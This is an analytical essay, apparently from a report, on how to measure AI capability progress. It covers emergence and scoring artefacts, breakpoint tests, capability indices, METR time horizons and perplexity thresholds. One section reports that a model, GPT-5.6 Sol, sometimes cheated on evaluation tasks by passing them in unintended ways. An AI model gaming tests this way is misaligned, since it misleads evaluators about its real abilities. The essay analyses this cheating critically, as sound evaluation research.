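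Their result shows performance rising above chance at the threshold and then climbing gradually, so the curve has a breakpoint rather than a step and is not quite a capability jump. A forecast based only on the flat part would still miss the rise. The value of 2.2 also cannot serve as a general warning level, because losses are not comparable between models that are trained on different texts or split text into tokens differently. OpenAI's proposed perplexity thresholds have a similar problem, since perplexity is another way of expressing loss.

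Some limits follow from a model's design. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) studies an artificial retrieval problem that a model cannot solve unless it has a minimum number of layers, the successive stages through which it processes text. The paper presents this as a counterexample to the mirage argument, and it is one for that problem. It is much harder to establish whether useful or dangerous tasks have equally strict requirements, because a model may find another way to do them.

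### Chance differences between training runs

Most studies of scale train one model at each size, so an effect of size cannot be told apart from luck. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained hundreds of small models on addition and counting, changing only the random seed, which sets a model's starting values and the order of its training data. They tested the addition models on numbers longer than those in training. At many sizes the models split into two groups, one that handled the longer numbers well and one that largely failed. Performance rose steadily with size for some seeds and jumped for others.

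The chance that a training run succeeded rose gradually with model size. If a successful run scores 90 and a failed run scores 0, and the chance of success at five increasing sizes is 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, the average score rises evenly from 9 to 81. A laboratory that trains one model at each size might get scores of 0, 0, 90, 90 and 90 and report a jump at the third size, while another might report a jump at the second or fourth.

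Zhao and colleagues found similar groups in a real language model. They reset the last part of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-0.5B with 80 different seeds and retrained each copy on a mixture of news and MMLU questions. When 5% of the mixture was MMLU, most copies scored near zero because they had not learned to answer in the required format. At 10%, they split into two groups, one near zero and one at or above the 25% expected from guessing. When MMLU made up more than 20% of the mixture, every copy scored about 25% or higher. A version of the model three times as large reliably reached that score with the 10% mixture.

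These groups also appeared in the loss on the correct answers, so all-or-nothing scoring was not the cause. Sometimes the groups were visible in the loss but not in the accuracy. A smoother score therefore does not always remove a jump. A jump also does not necessarily mark the size at which an ability first becomes possible, since some smaller models had already acquired it. Zhao and colleagues did find a minimum size in their addition experiments, but it was well below the size at which most runs succeeded. Nobody has repeated a frontier training run 80 times, and resetting part of a small model is only a substitute for training a large one from scratch.

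Abilities can also appear abruptly within a single training run. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined saved versions of small language models with 14 to 410 million parameters, using ten seeds for each size. On a task that required copying a repeated sequence, the probability of the right answer stayed very low, then rose sharply between one saved version and the next. Larger models learned the task earlier on average, and all ten seeds learned it at each of the two largest sizes.

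The researchers traced the change to attention patterns, which determine how much weight a model gives to each earlier token. When they transplanted the new patterns into the version saved just before the change, that version recovered most of the missing performance. This is good evidence of a real internal change, at least for simple tasks in small models. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports similar evidence from five training runs, in which word length, the variety of errors and the statistical spread of correct words all shifted together between about steps 230 and 250.

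### Jumps that averages hide

The mirage argument starts from the observation that training loss falls smoothly, but that loss is an average over an enormous amount of text. If one token in 10,000 depends on a certain ability, and the loss on those tokens suddenly drops from 3 to 1, the average falls by only 0.0002. Schaeffer and colleagues' derivation requires the loss on the task's own tokens to fall smoothly, which a smooth average does not guarantee.

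In one experiment in *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023), a language model's command of short phrases improved in clear steps while its overall loss on new text fell gradually. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025) reveals many separate breakthroughs by breaking the loss down by individual example and by the direction in which training changes the model's parameters. The total loss looks smoother when there are more breakthroughs and their timing differs more. An index that combines many benchmarks can similarly hide a jump in one ability.

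Training a model directly on the test task is one way to look for an ability before it appears in ordinary testing. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) does this with models of 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters, using MMLU and a set of mathematical word problems. In Zhao and colleagues' summary, the ability emerged earlier at some sizes, which suggests that smaller models had the capacity for the task but had seen too little of it in training. A score near zero may therefore mean that a model needs more training on the task, which a company or an outsider could provide later without building a larger model.

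### Average steps and full completions on a 32-step test

The UK government's AI Security Institute tests whether AI agents can take full control of a simulated company network, which requires 32 steps. In April 2026, it reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average and never reached the end, while Claude Mythos Preview completed 22 on average and finished all 32 in three of ten attempts.

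| Model | Average steps completed | Full completions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 of 32 | None |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 22 of 32 | 3 of 10 attempts |

Mythos Preview was 38% better by average steps completed, and it was the first model to complete the whole test. The full completion is less surprising given the gain in average steps.

If the steps were independent and equally hard, and an attempt ended at the first failure, an average of 16 steps would imply a success rate of about 95.3% per step and a completion rate of 22%. An average of 22 steps would imply 97.6% per step and a completion rate of 46%. On these assumptions, the completion rate would have roughly doubled, and Opus 4.6 would have been expected to finish occasionally.

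Both models finished less often than the formula predicts. The most likely reason is that some steps are harder than others, so attempts tend to end at the same few steps. If one late step stops a model every time, its average score can still be fairly high while its completion rate is zero, and completions will rise suddenly once it solves that step. But ten attempts are too few to tell whether the shortfall is real. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true completion rate from about 7% to 65%, which includes the predicted 46%.

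The average of 22 out of 32 steps is low because one failure usually prevents the model from trying the later steps. It does not mean that the model has a 69% chance of success at each step. If it did, and the steps were independent, the model would complete all 32 steps in only about six of every million attempts.

### Three time horizons for one model

METR's time horizon also depends on scoring, because METR has to decide whether each attempt at a task succeeded. That decision became difficult with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which sometimes cheated by passing a task in a way the task was not supposed to allow. In June 2026 METR gave the model a time horizon of 11.3 hours when it counted cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours when it left them out, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes.

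The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest. At the long-run pace of one doubling every seven months, that difference equals more than two and a half years of progress. By the previous section's measure, changing the scoring rule for the same model and outputs would therefore produce a larger jump than almost any new model.

METR can't reliably measure time horizons beyond 16 hours because its present set has too few longer tasks, and this limit magnifies the effect. If a model succeeds on most of the long tasks, its fitted curve reaches 50% beyond the limit, so METR has to extrapolate. Suppose, for example, that the odds of success halve whenever the length of the task doubles. A model that completes 40% of 16-hour tasks then has a time horizon of about 11 hours. At 80% the horizon is 64 hours, and at 94% it is about 250 hours. The rise from 80% to 94% adds nearly 190 hours, and counting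 a handful of disputed attempts as successes can raise the success rate by that much.

METR does not consider the three GPT-5.6 Sol figures robust. Only the 11.3-hour figure is within the range METR considers reliable, but it counts every cheated attempt as a failure, and some of those attempts might have succeeded honestly if the shortcut had not existed. The 71-hour and 270-hour figures do not establish that the model can do tasks of those lengths.

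### When a scoring artefact is still a practical jump

An all-or-nothing score is appropriate when the harm itself is all-or-nothing. If an attacker gains nothing until the last of 32 steps, a rise from 3% to 52% in completed attacks is a large increase in danger, even if the model's success rate on each step has risen by only 8 points. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the best measure arguably depends on what people care about. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) also relays the point that a continuous curve can contain a practically significant jump when it crosses from below a baseline to above it. But if the earlier steps do damage of their own, for example by exposing private data, counting only completed attacks misses that harm.

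The number of attempts matters just as much. With 90% success per step, a single attempt at the 32-step task succeeds 3% of the time, but the chance of at least one success rises to 29% with ten independent attempts and 97% with a hundred. For an attacker who can keep trying unnoticed, the practical jump therefore comes earlier than the jump in the completion rate. If one failure alerts the defenders, the single-attempt rate is more relevant. The UK institute's range had no active defenders, so its results do not show which case applies to a well-protected company.

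Evaluators can judge danger by full completions and still use partial scores to anticipate it. Suppose a company's threshold is a 50% completion rate on a 32-step task, and it wants to begin preparing at 10%. Between those two points, the model's error rate per step falls from 6.9% to 2.1%. If the error rate halves every six months, the company has about ten months to prepare. But a model with a true completion rate of 10% has a 35% chance of failing all ten attempts in a test. The company would then measure a completion rate of zero and might not start preparing, even though the average number of steps completed would already show substantial progress.

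This warning depends on steady progress at every step. It fails if one step is a bottleneck that a new model suddenly overcomes, or if training produces one of the abrupt internal changes that Baherwani and colleagues observed. Reporting the success rate for each step would help identify a bottleneck by showing where attempts end. Testing that step repeatedly on its own would show whether models are getting closer to completing it.

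The three GPT-5.6 Sol values are a different kind of artefact. The difference between 11.3 and 270 hours does not reflect a difference in ability, because all three values describe the same attempts. A company testing whether the model can do long tasks honestly should not count the cheated attempts as successes. If it is also worried that the model will get around restrictions, it should count them in a separate test of that behaviour, since they are direct evidence of it.

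## Telling a faster trend from a single jump

Even with sound scoring, evaluators can't tell from one model that beats the trend whether progress has sped up or made a one-off jump. The two call for different responses, because more frequent testing helps with acceleration but does little against a jump.

### Three patterns that start alike

Suppose a company releases one model per quarter, and its scores have been rising by 4 points each time. The latest model scored 150, and the next scores 158. The scores could then continue in at least three ways:

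| Pattern | 1st new model | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step, then the old pace | 158 | 162 | 166 | 170 | 174 |
| Lasting change of pace | 158 | 166 | 174 | 182 | 190 |
| Burst of three quarters | 158 | 166 | 174 | 178 | 182 |

The first new model can't tell these patterns apart, because it gives one number and there are two unknowns:

points above trend = size of step + (extra pace × time since the break)

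The first model after the break came one quarter later and scored 4 points above the old trend. A single 4-point jump would explain that score, but so would progress that was faster by 4 points a quarter, or a 2-point jump combined with progress that was faster by 2 points a quarter. The second model's score distinguishes a single jump from faster progress, but a temporary burst and a lasting increase in pace look identical until the fourth model. A burst might also bring forward progress that would have come later, in which case progress would then slow and scores would return to the old trend.

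Measurement error makes the wait longer. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro an ECI score of 154.0, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4. That interval is nearly 7 points wide, but the patterns in the table differ by only 4 points after two models.

Analysts usually look for acceleration by fitting a line that can bend at a breakpoint, then dividing the slope after the bend by the slope before it. If the line can bend but not jump, a single step also produces a high slope ratio. Fixing the bend at the model that scored 150 gives these ratios:

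| Pattern | After 1 new model | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 | After 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step, then the old pace | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Lasting change of pace | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Burst of three quarters | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.7 |

An analyst who reports that the pace has doubled after the first model would report this in all three cases. The step's ratio then falls slowly towards 1. This is also a reason to be cautious about slope ratios based on one new model, such as those Anthropic calculated for Mythos Preview.

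### Putting models and benchmarks on one scale

A slope ratio needs a series long enough to have two slopes, and most benchmarks become too easy within months or a few years. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, join many short series into a long one. Their method is also the basis of the ECI. It predicts each score from three numbers:

score = σ(α × (C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x))

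C is the model's capability, and D is the benchmark's difficulty. The slope α describes how quickly the benchmark's scores rise with capability, and it is lower when the tasks vary widely in difficulty. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. If capability equals difficulty, the predicted score is 50%.

The next table applies the formula to three invented benchmarks, each with a slope of 3. The capabilities are the paper's own estimates.

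| Model | Capability | Difficulty 0 | Difficulty 2 | Difficulty 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.60 | 99% | 23% | 0.1% |
| o1 | 2.28 | 99.9% | 70% | 0.6% |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | almost 100% | 88% | 1.7% |

Only the middle benchmark separates the models clearly. However, evaluators can compare a model tested on the easy and middle benchmarks with one tested on the middle and hard benchmarks, because both have a score on the middle one.

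The data include 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible pairs of model and benchmark. Ho and colleagues dropped any model with results on three benchmarks or fewer because it would provide too few links. They then fitted the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that bring the predicted scores closest to the actual ones, with a small penalty for large values. The fit uses neither release dates nor computing power, so the steady rise in capability over time is a result rather than an assumption.

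The scores alone do not determine the scale. All the predictions stay the same if an analyst doubles every slope and halves every capability and difficulty, or if the analyst adds 1 to every capability and difficulty. The researchers fix the scale by setting the slope to 1 and the difficulty to 0 for one benchmark, a commonsense test called WinoGrande.

This choice has little bearing on acceleration. Stretching the scale multiplies both slopes by the same factor and shifting it changes neither, so the ratio of the slopes stays the same. A scale that stretched more at the top than at the bottom would change the ratio, but the formula's S-shape rules that out. The data do not strongly favour the S-shape, because a version with straight lines cut off at 0% and 100% predicted held-out scores about as well.

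Ho and colleagues measure progress using only models that set a new record at release. The record rose by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 0.67.

### How often the method raises a false alarm

The researchers tested their detector on simulated data, where they knew whether progress had sped up. In a typical run, 600 models appeared over ten years, and the pace of progress changed at a known date. Each model had scores on a random quarter of 30 benchmarks. Using only these scores, the detector estimated the models' capabilities, fitted a line with one bend, and estimated the date of the bend. It reported an acceleration if the ratio of the slope after the bend to the slope before it exceeded a set threshold.

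With moderate noise, the program detected a doubling of pace within two to three months when every model sped up. At the invented rate of 60 models a year, 10 to 15 new models would appear in that time, and only some would set records. Noise had the largest effect on detection time. Raising it from half the baseline level to four times that level made detection 4.1 times as slow on average. Detection was 27% faster when all models accelerated than when a quarter did. Surprisingly, the size of the acceleration made little difference.

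The detector performed much worse on data with a steady trend, where it falsely reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average. That rate ranged from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. Ho and colleagues call the method "ad hoc" and recommend it only for flagging cases that deserve a closer look.

The free breakpoint is probably part of the reason. A program that can put the bend anywhere will place it where random variation most resembles a change of pace. If there were ten independent places to check, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the program would raise at least one false alarm in 40% of steady series. Neighbouring dates share most of their data, so searching raises the false-alarm rate by less than this example suggests.

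An alarm is still evidence that progress has sped up, but how confident the analyst should then be depends on what they believed beforehand. Suppose the analyst puts the chance of an acceleration at 20%, and the detector never misses a real one. With a false-alarm rate of 38%, an alarm raises that chance to 40%. With the lowest false-alarm rate in the tests, it would rise to 64%, and with the highest, only to 32%.

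These tests compared a steady trend with a lasting change in pace. They did not include a one-time jump followed by a return to the old pace, so the 38% does not measure how often a jump would be mistaken for an acceleration.

### The near miss in April 2024

On real data, the program placed the break in April 2024. The slope was 0.352 units a year before the break and 0.689 after it, or very roughly 8 and 16 points a year on the ECI. The later slope is 1.95 times the earlier one, just under the threshold of 2.

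The later slope would have reached the threshold at 0.704, only 0.015 units a year higher than it was. The interval for the whole-period slope is 0.22 units wide, and each half of the record contains less data than the whole. The data therefore can't distinguish a ratio of 1.95 from one of 2.05, and the near miss should not count as evidence against acceleration. Even if the ratio had been 2.05, the false-alarm rate would have been a good reason not to treat the break as established. Almost all the information here is in the size of the ratio, not in whether it passed the threshold.

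The ratio also depends on when the data begin. The main analysis starts in 2023. Adding the sparse earlier data moved the break to the middle of 2024 and lowered the ratio to 1.7.

Another measure, METR's time horizon, gives some support. Ho and colleagues point out that its doubling time fell from seven months to four in 2024, making growth 1.75 times as fast. Epoch AI has since estimated that METR's series accelerated by 40%, with the break in October 2024, and that Epoch's own index accelerated by 90%. The agreement between the two series is helpful but limited evidence, because they track many of the same models and a single unusual release can affect both.

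Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, are the likely cause. Every model that set a record after the start of October 2024 was a reasoning model. Their arrival could have produced a step, a faster pace or both, which the paper's estimates can be used to check roughly. OpenAI's GPT-4o, from May 2024, scored 1.77, and its reasoning model o1, from December 2024, scored 2.28. That is a gain of 0.51 units in about seven months, compared with about 0.32 at the average pace of 0.55 a year. GPT-5 scored 2.65 in August 2025, so capability rose at about 0.58 units a year after o1, which is slower than the fitted 0.689 but well above the earlier 0.352. The change in 2024 therefore looks like a step followed by a faster pace, with some of the step included in the fitted rate. A rate calculated from two models is crude, but the estimates show no sign that progress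 returned to its old speed.

### TasteVal and the break of December 2025

A later case gives much stronger evidence of a break, at least on one measure. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, P-Zero Research, 2026) tests how well models design experiments and interpret the results. Each of its eight AI research tasks allows 40 hours on one graphics processor. The model under test proposes the experiments, and a second model, the same in every run, writes the code and carries them out. The researchers also paid 24 experienced people to attempt the tasks under the same limits, and used the best human attempt at each task as the standard.

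The researchers' main measure is the compute multiplier. If the expert needs 40 hours of computing to reach a score and a model needs 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, 2.30, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. For models far from human level, they chain comparisons through two reference models.

The multiplier doubled every 14.0 months before December 2025 and every 3.0 months after it. The intervals are wide, at 6.6 to 54 months before the break and 1.7 to 5.0 after, but they do not overlap. To find the break, the researchers considered the release date of each model that had at least three models on either side. They fitted separate lines before and after each date and compared them with a single line:

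F = ((error of one line − error of two lines) ÷ 2) ÷ (error of two lines ÷ (number of models − 4))

Here "error" is the sum of squared distances from the line. F is higher when the two lines fit better, but the formula lowers it to account for their two extra parameters. F was highest, at 26.5, for 11 December 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5.2.

Unlike the detector of Ho and colleagues, this test corrects for the search. Jaffe and Sherburn ran the same search on 3,000 artificial series with no break, and fewer than one in a thousand gave a value that high. The correction made a considerable difference when they measured how good each model's final result was, regardless of the computing it had used. The highest F on that measure was 7.2. For 17 models and a break date chosen in advance, the standard formula puts the probability of such a value by chance below 1%. After the correction it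 was 12%, so they reported no break. A single trend fits the final results, with quality doubling every 14.6 months.

The same models on the same tasks show a sharp acceleration on one measure and no clear acceleration on the other. This can happen because scores usually improve slowly near the end of a run, so a model slightly ahead of the expert may reach the expert's final score many hours earlier. Opus 5.5, for example, needed less than half the computing, but its final results were only 14% better. A company worried about faster AI research has reason to watch the compute multiplier, since it measures how much further a fixed stock of processors would go. It does not show that models have begun to produce much better research. The researchers had another model classify 540 submissions by originality, and it found none with a newly invented component.

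The scores after the break show a faster trend, not just a single jump. GPT-5.2 had a multiplier of 0.28. If progress had continued at the old pace from there, the best model nine months later would have had a multiplier of about 0.45, but Opus 5.5 had one of 2.30. There may also have been a jump, because GPT-5.2's multiplier was more than twice that of Claude Opus 4.5, released shortly before it. But the later GPT-5.4 scored only 0.21, and the error bars are too wide to tell. When Jaffe and Sherburn fitted a line that could bend but not jump, the doubling time after the break was 2.5 months, close to their main estimate.

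The break is well supported, but its date is less certain. The researchers repeated the analysis on 1,000 random resamples of the tasks and runs, and the break fell on GPT-5.2's release in 48% of them and on GPT-5.4's in another 20%. When they removed the two newest models, a break still appeared in 82% of the resamples.

The faster pace could still be a temporary burst, since nine months is a short record. Jaffe and Sherburn suggest that progress could slow if further gains require new ideas instead of better tuning and adaptation. When they put their faster rate into one existing forecasting model, the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation, and it would be wrong if the faster pace lasted only a year.

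### Two models above the UK cyber trend

The UK's AI Security Institute faced the same question with much less data after the break. It tracks how well models carry out cyber tasks on their own, and in 2026 two models exceeded its trend. The institute said it was too early to judge whether they marked a new trend.

That caution was justified, because in the invented series two models give a slope ratio of 1.6 after a step and 2.0 after a change of pace, and ordinary measurement error can easily hide the difference. The test used for TasteVal would not have considered a break there, because it requires three models on each side. But a company that has to decide on safeguards may not be able to wait for a third model. Two models above the trend already show that the trend underestimates current ability, whatever the next model scores.

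### Objections to the index

The most obvious weakness of the Rosetta Stone method is that it reduces many abilities to one number. In the paper's results, Claude models do better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that requires interpreting images, while Google's Gemini models show roughly the reverse. If companies shift their effort towards coding and the index contains many coding tests, the index can speed up while other abilities do not. A general index can also miss most of a speed-up in one area. Jaffe and Sherburn plotted their compute multiplier against the ECI, a general index, instead of time and still found a break at GPT-5.2. Before the break, the multiplier doubled with every 15.7 ECI points, and afterwards it doubled with every 4.6.

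Companies might also improve their scores by training for particular benchmarks. Ho and colleagues compared benchmarks whose results the companies publish with benchmarks whose results they do not. Estimated capabilities were 0.12 units higher on the published ones, or about two and a half months of progress. Random splits of the benchmarks often produced a difference of that size, so this is weak evidence of such training and does not rule out a small effect.

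I think the scarcity of record-setting models is a more serious problem for slope ratios. Epoch AI reports that GPT-4 led the ECI for roughly a year after its release in March 2023. The main data in the Rosetta Stone paper start in 2023 and the break falls in April 2024, so a single model held the record for most of the period that determines the earlier slope. Far more records determine the later slope. TasteVal has a similar imbalance, with six frontier models before December 2025 and eleven from then on, which is why its earlier doubling time could be anywhere from 6.6 to 54 months. The earlier pace is often the less certain half of the ratio, even though disputes about acceleration tend to focus on the newest models. Once a faster pace is established, analysts also have to decide whether it becomes the new baseline.

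Changes in the set of benchmarks also make the trend harder to interpret. When Ho and colleagues randomly removed some benchmarks, the overall slope usually stayed between 0.43 and 0.64 units a year. This is reassuring about the long-run trend, but less so about the most recent scores. The researchers think they overestimate the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models have done well on them yet. The first model to succeed on one may therefore get too high a capability score, which would look like acceleration for a while. The weighting of benchmarks is also arbitrary, since splitting one into two equal halves doubles its influence without changing the questions.

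### OpenAI's alternative: base-model perplexity

Using the same test for every model would avoid the stitching. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposes the perplexity of base models, the measure on which OpenAI's suggested industry-wide thresholds are based. A base model has been through pretraining, the long first stage in which it learns to predict text, but not the later training that turns it into a useful assistant. Its log-perplexity is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so a lower value means better predictions.

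OpenAI published this value for 13 of its models, measured on a fixed set of its own code that it had kept out of training. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. If these values use natural logarithms, the typical probability of the correct token rose from 37% to 40%. Despite the small numerical change, OpenAI credits GPT-4 with the ability to reason productively in steps. A model at about 0.76 (47%) began to solve open mathematical problems.

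In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two lines to log-perplexity over time and found a break in February 2026. Log-perplexity fell by 0.022 a year before the break and by 0.156 a year after it, 7.1 times as fast. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one. Pachocki expects further new abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, but says OpenAI does not know what they will be and may not be testing for them.

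The old rate of 0.022 a year seems to combine one large step with a long period of little improvement, during which OpenAI may have been making smaller and cheaper models. Log-perplexity fell by 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, which were released less than a year and a half apart. At the old rate, that drop would have taken more than three and a half years. The new rate is also based on less than a year of data. Progress has clearly been much faster in 2026, but 7.1 is a poor estimate of how much faster than usual it has been.

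OpenAI attributes the acceleration mainly to long-term investment in research and computing, and only partly to automation. If that is right, some of the acceleration may be the delayed result of a few large projects, which would make a burst more plausible. But the company also says AI systems contributed meaningfully to the design of its latest models, and their contribution could grow.

Perplexity avoids the objection about changing benchmarks because every model is tested on the same text. It also changes smoothly, since the scoring isn't all-or-nothing. But it is still a single number, and it barely reflects the rise of reasoning models, the likely cause of the 2024 acceleration. The ECI trend speeds up in April 2024 and OpenAI's series speeds up 22 months later, so a company that watched only perplexity would have missed the first acceleration.

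Mint's *What is perplexity metric* quotes Pachocki acknowledging two further weaknesses. Perplexity does not correspond to any task people care about, so a limit at 0.70 would give no direct information about cyberattacks or biological weapons. No model could predict all text perfectly, and the lowest achievable value, or floor, is unknown. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would remove more than a third of the remaining avoidable error if the floor were 0.60, but about a ninth if it were 0.20. Near the floor, the fall in perplexity could appear to slow while ability was rising quickly, so a stable slope would be poor evidence that progress had not accelerated.

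In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers perplexity a good candidate for one of several tracking measures. He quotes a commenter from METR who prefers it to computing power because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computing power more efficiently. PYMNTS notes in *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* that Pachocki did not name a first limit or a date for one.

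## Choosing the baseline and removing the trend

Analysts have to estimate the score that the earlier trend would have produced, because it can't be observed. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) propose a common test for automated AI research that outsiders could audit. It involves measuring progress, determining a baseline trend, and checking whether a new model breaks it. Determining the trend takes most of the judgement, and two careful analysts who do it differently can reach opposite verdicts on the same model.

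### Detrending a short series

Detrending means subtracting the expected trend from a series so that only departures from it remain. The analyst must choose a scale (raw values or logarithms), a form for the trend, a period to fit and a set of models.

Suppose the best time horizon in an industry has roughly doubled every six months. The analyst takes logarithms to base 2, so that each unit is one doubling, and fits a straight line to all six models:

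| Month | Time horizon (minutes) | Logarithm | Trend | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | −0.2 |
| 6 | 10.6 | 3.4 | 3.0 | +0.4 |
| 12 | 13.9 | 3.8 | 4.0 | −0.2 |
| 18 | 27.9 | 4.8 | 5.0 | −0.2 |
| 24 | 84.4 | 6.4 | 6.0 | +0.4 |
| 30 | 111.4 | 6.8 | 7.0 | −0.2 |

For month 36, the line predicts a horizon of 256 minutes, which is 8.0 on the logarithmic scale. A new model reaches 512 minutes, or 9.0. Its residual is +1.0, so it has twice the predicted horizon and is six months early.

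The analyst then compares this residual with the usual scatter:

scatter = √(sum of squared residuals ÷ (number of models − 2)) = √(0.48 ÷ 4) = 0.35

The new model's horizon of 512 minutes is not a clear jump, even though it is 2.9 times the usual scatter above the trend. Six points do not fix the trend line exactly, and the uncertainty grows as the line extends beyond them. Including this uncertainty raises the expected error of the prediction to 0.47 doublings. With so few earlier models, a 95% range extends 2.8 times that far from the prediction, or 1.3 doublings, if the errors are independent and follow a bell curve. A model would need a horizon of about 640 minutes to exceed that range.

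A straight line fitted to the raw minutes predicts only 119 minutes for month 36, while the logarithmic trend predicts 256. A model exactly on the logarithmic trend would therefore be about five times the expected error above the raw line. The raw line also gives the first model a horizon of minus 13 minutes, which is a good reason to reject that line.

The analyst has to leave the new model out of the fit. Including it would pull the end of the line towards the new model and shrink its residual from 1.0 to 0.54, so the model would appear to be 45% above trend instead of 100%.

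### How the starting date changes the verdict

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) shows how much the fitting period matters. In January, METR published doubling times for trends that start in three different years. Each one implies a different amount of ordinary growth:

predicted growth = 2^(days ÷ doubling time)

| Trend fitted since | Doubling time | Predicted growth in 180 days | Position of a fourfold rise |
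|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196.5 days | 1.9 times | 213 days ahead |
| 2023 | 130.8 days | 2.6 times | 82 days ahead |
| 2024 | 88.6 days | 4.1 times | 3 days behind |

A fourfold rise in time horizon over 180 days puts a model seven months ahead of the longest trend but is ordinary progress on the shortest. The rise from GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.6 was close to this. METR's January table gives GPT-5, released in August 2025, a horizon of 214 minutes. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives Opus 4.6, released about six months later, a horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes, which is 3.4 times as long. Measured from GPT-5, Opus 4.6 was more than five months ahead of the 2019 trend but nearly a month behind the 2024 trend.

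The long trend uses more data, so a few unusual releases cannot change its slope much. However, it includes GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which METR did not test on its new tasks. METR kept their values from the older task set and joined the two series. It gives no interval for the trend since 2024.

Later results allow a partial test of the two periods. According to the forum post *METR Time Horizons*, METR's original report of March 2025 suggested that the doubling time might have fallen to between three and five months in 2024, but only six data points supported this. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026), written by one of the report's main authors, states that horizons rose about sixfold in the nine months after the report. Over nine months, a seven-month doubling time predicts 2.4-fold growth, while doubling times of three to five months predict between 3.5-fold and 8-fold growth. The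 six recent points gave the better forecast. This is a good reason to use a short baseline when the pace has changed, though one success does not show that short baselines usually forecast better. The forum post also predicted a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) accounted for a sizable share of computing spending.

The set of tasks also affects the trend. On METR's older tasks, the doubling time since 2024 was 108.9 days, which predicts growth of 3.1 times in 180 days instead of 4.1. When METR changed the tasks, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57% while GPT-5's rose by 55%, so the trend became steeper although the models were the same. METR considers the new set better, but thinks it probably has a slightly different mix of difficulty and therefore a slightly different trend.

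### Corrections that fall on the newest models

METR revised its values again on 3 March 2026. Its fitting program had included a penalty that made each model's success curve too shallow. This tended to lower the horizons of weak models and raise those of strong ones, and both errors make progress look faster. The correction reduced recent models' horizons by up to 20%. A 20% fall is about a third of a doubling, or four weeks of progress at the pace since 2024 and nine weeks at the pace since 2019. The doubling times in the table above predate the correction, so they are probably a little too short.

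The choice of tasks has a larger effect. About 15% of METR's tasks are public. When METR left them out, most models' time horizons changed by 5–10%, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. The difference came almost entirely from a handful of research-engineering tasks on which the model did very well. Anthropic said it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR found no sign of memorisation in simple checks. On the private tasks, Opus 4.6 had roughly twice the horizon of GPT-5, almost exactly the increase the 2019 trend predicts for six months. Leaving out the public tasks therefore removes the five-month jump.

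Task lengths are uncertain too. METR had human completion times for only 5 of the 31 tasks in its January set that take eight hours or more, and researchers estimated the rest. By METR's analysis, 80% of such estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. The lengths of the tasks that appear longest are likely to be overestimated, because an upward error makes a task more likely to rank among the longest. This inflates the horizons of models near the limit of the test. METR's rough correction lowers the Opus 4.6 horizon by 25–40%, though METR is very unsure of the size of the effect.

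Most of the alternatives that METR tried lowered the newest models' horizons, and few had much effect on the older ones. The usual scatter around a trend comes from those older models, so it understates the uncertainty in a high newest value. The results still generally stayed within METR's published intervals, but those often extend a factor of two in each direction, so measurement error alone could put a model one doubling above trend.

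### Fixed and moving baselines

Once progress speeds up, evaluators have to decide whether the faster pace becomes normal. A fixed baseline keeps the same reference period permanently, while a moving baseline updates it as new results arrive. Suppose a general index rises by 5 points in one year, then by 10, 20 and 40, and a company must act when progress is five times the baseline:

| Year | Points gained | Ratio to year 1 | Ratio to the preceding year |
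|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1 | none |
| 2 | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 20 | 4 | 2 |
| 4 | 40 | 8 | 2 |

The company must act in year 4 under the fixed baseline but never under the moving baseline, even if the yearly gain keeps doubling for another decade and reaches 40,960 points.

A longer moving window behaves more like a fixed baseline. If the company compares each year with the average of the preceding three, the ratio settles at 3.4. With four years it is 4.3, and with five it is 5.2, just over the limit. A policy of acting at "five times the recent rate" can be strict or impossible to trigger, depending on how many years count as recent.

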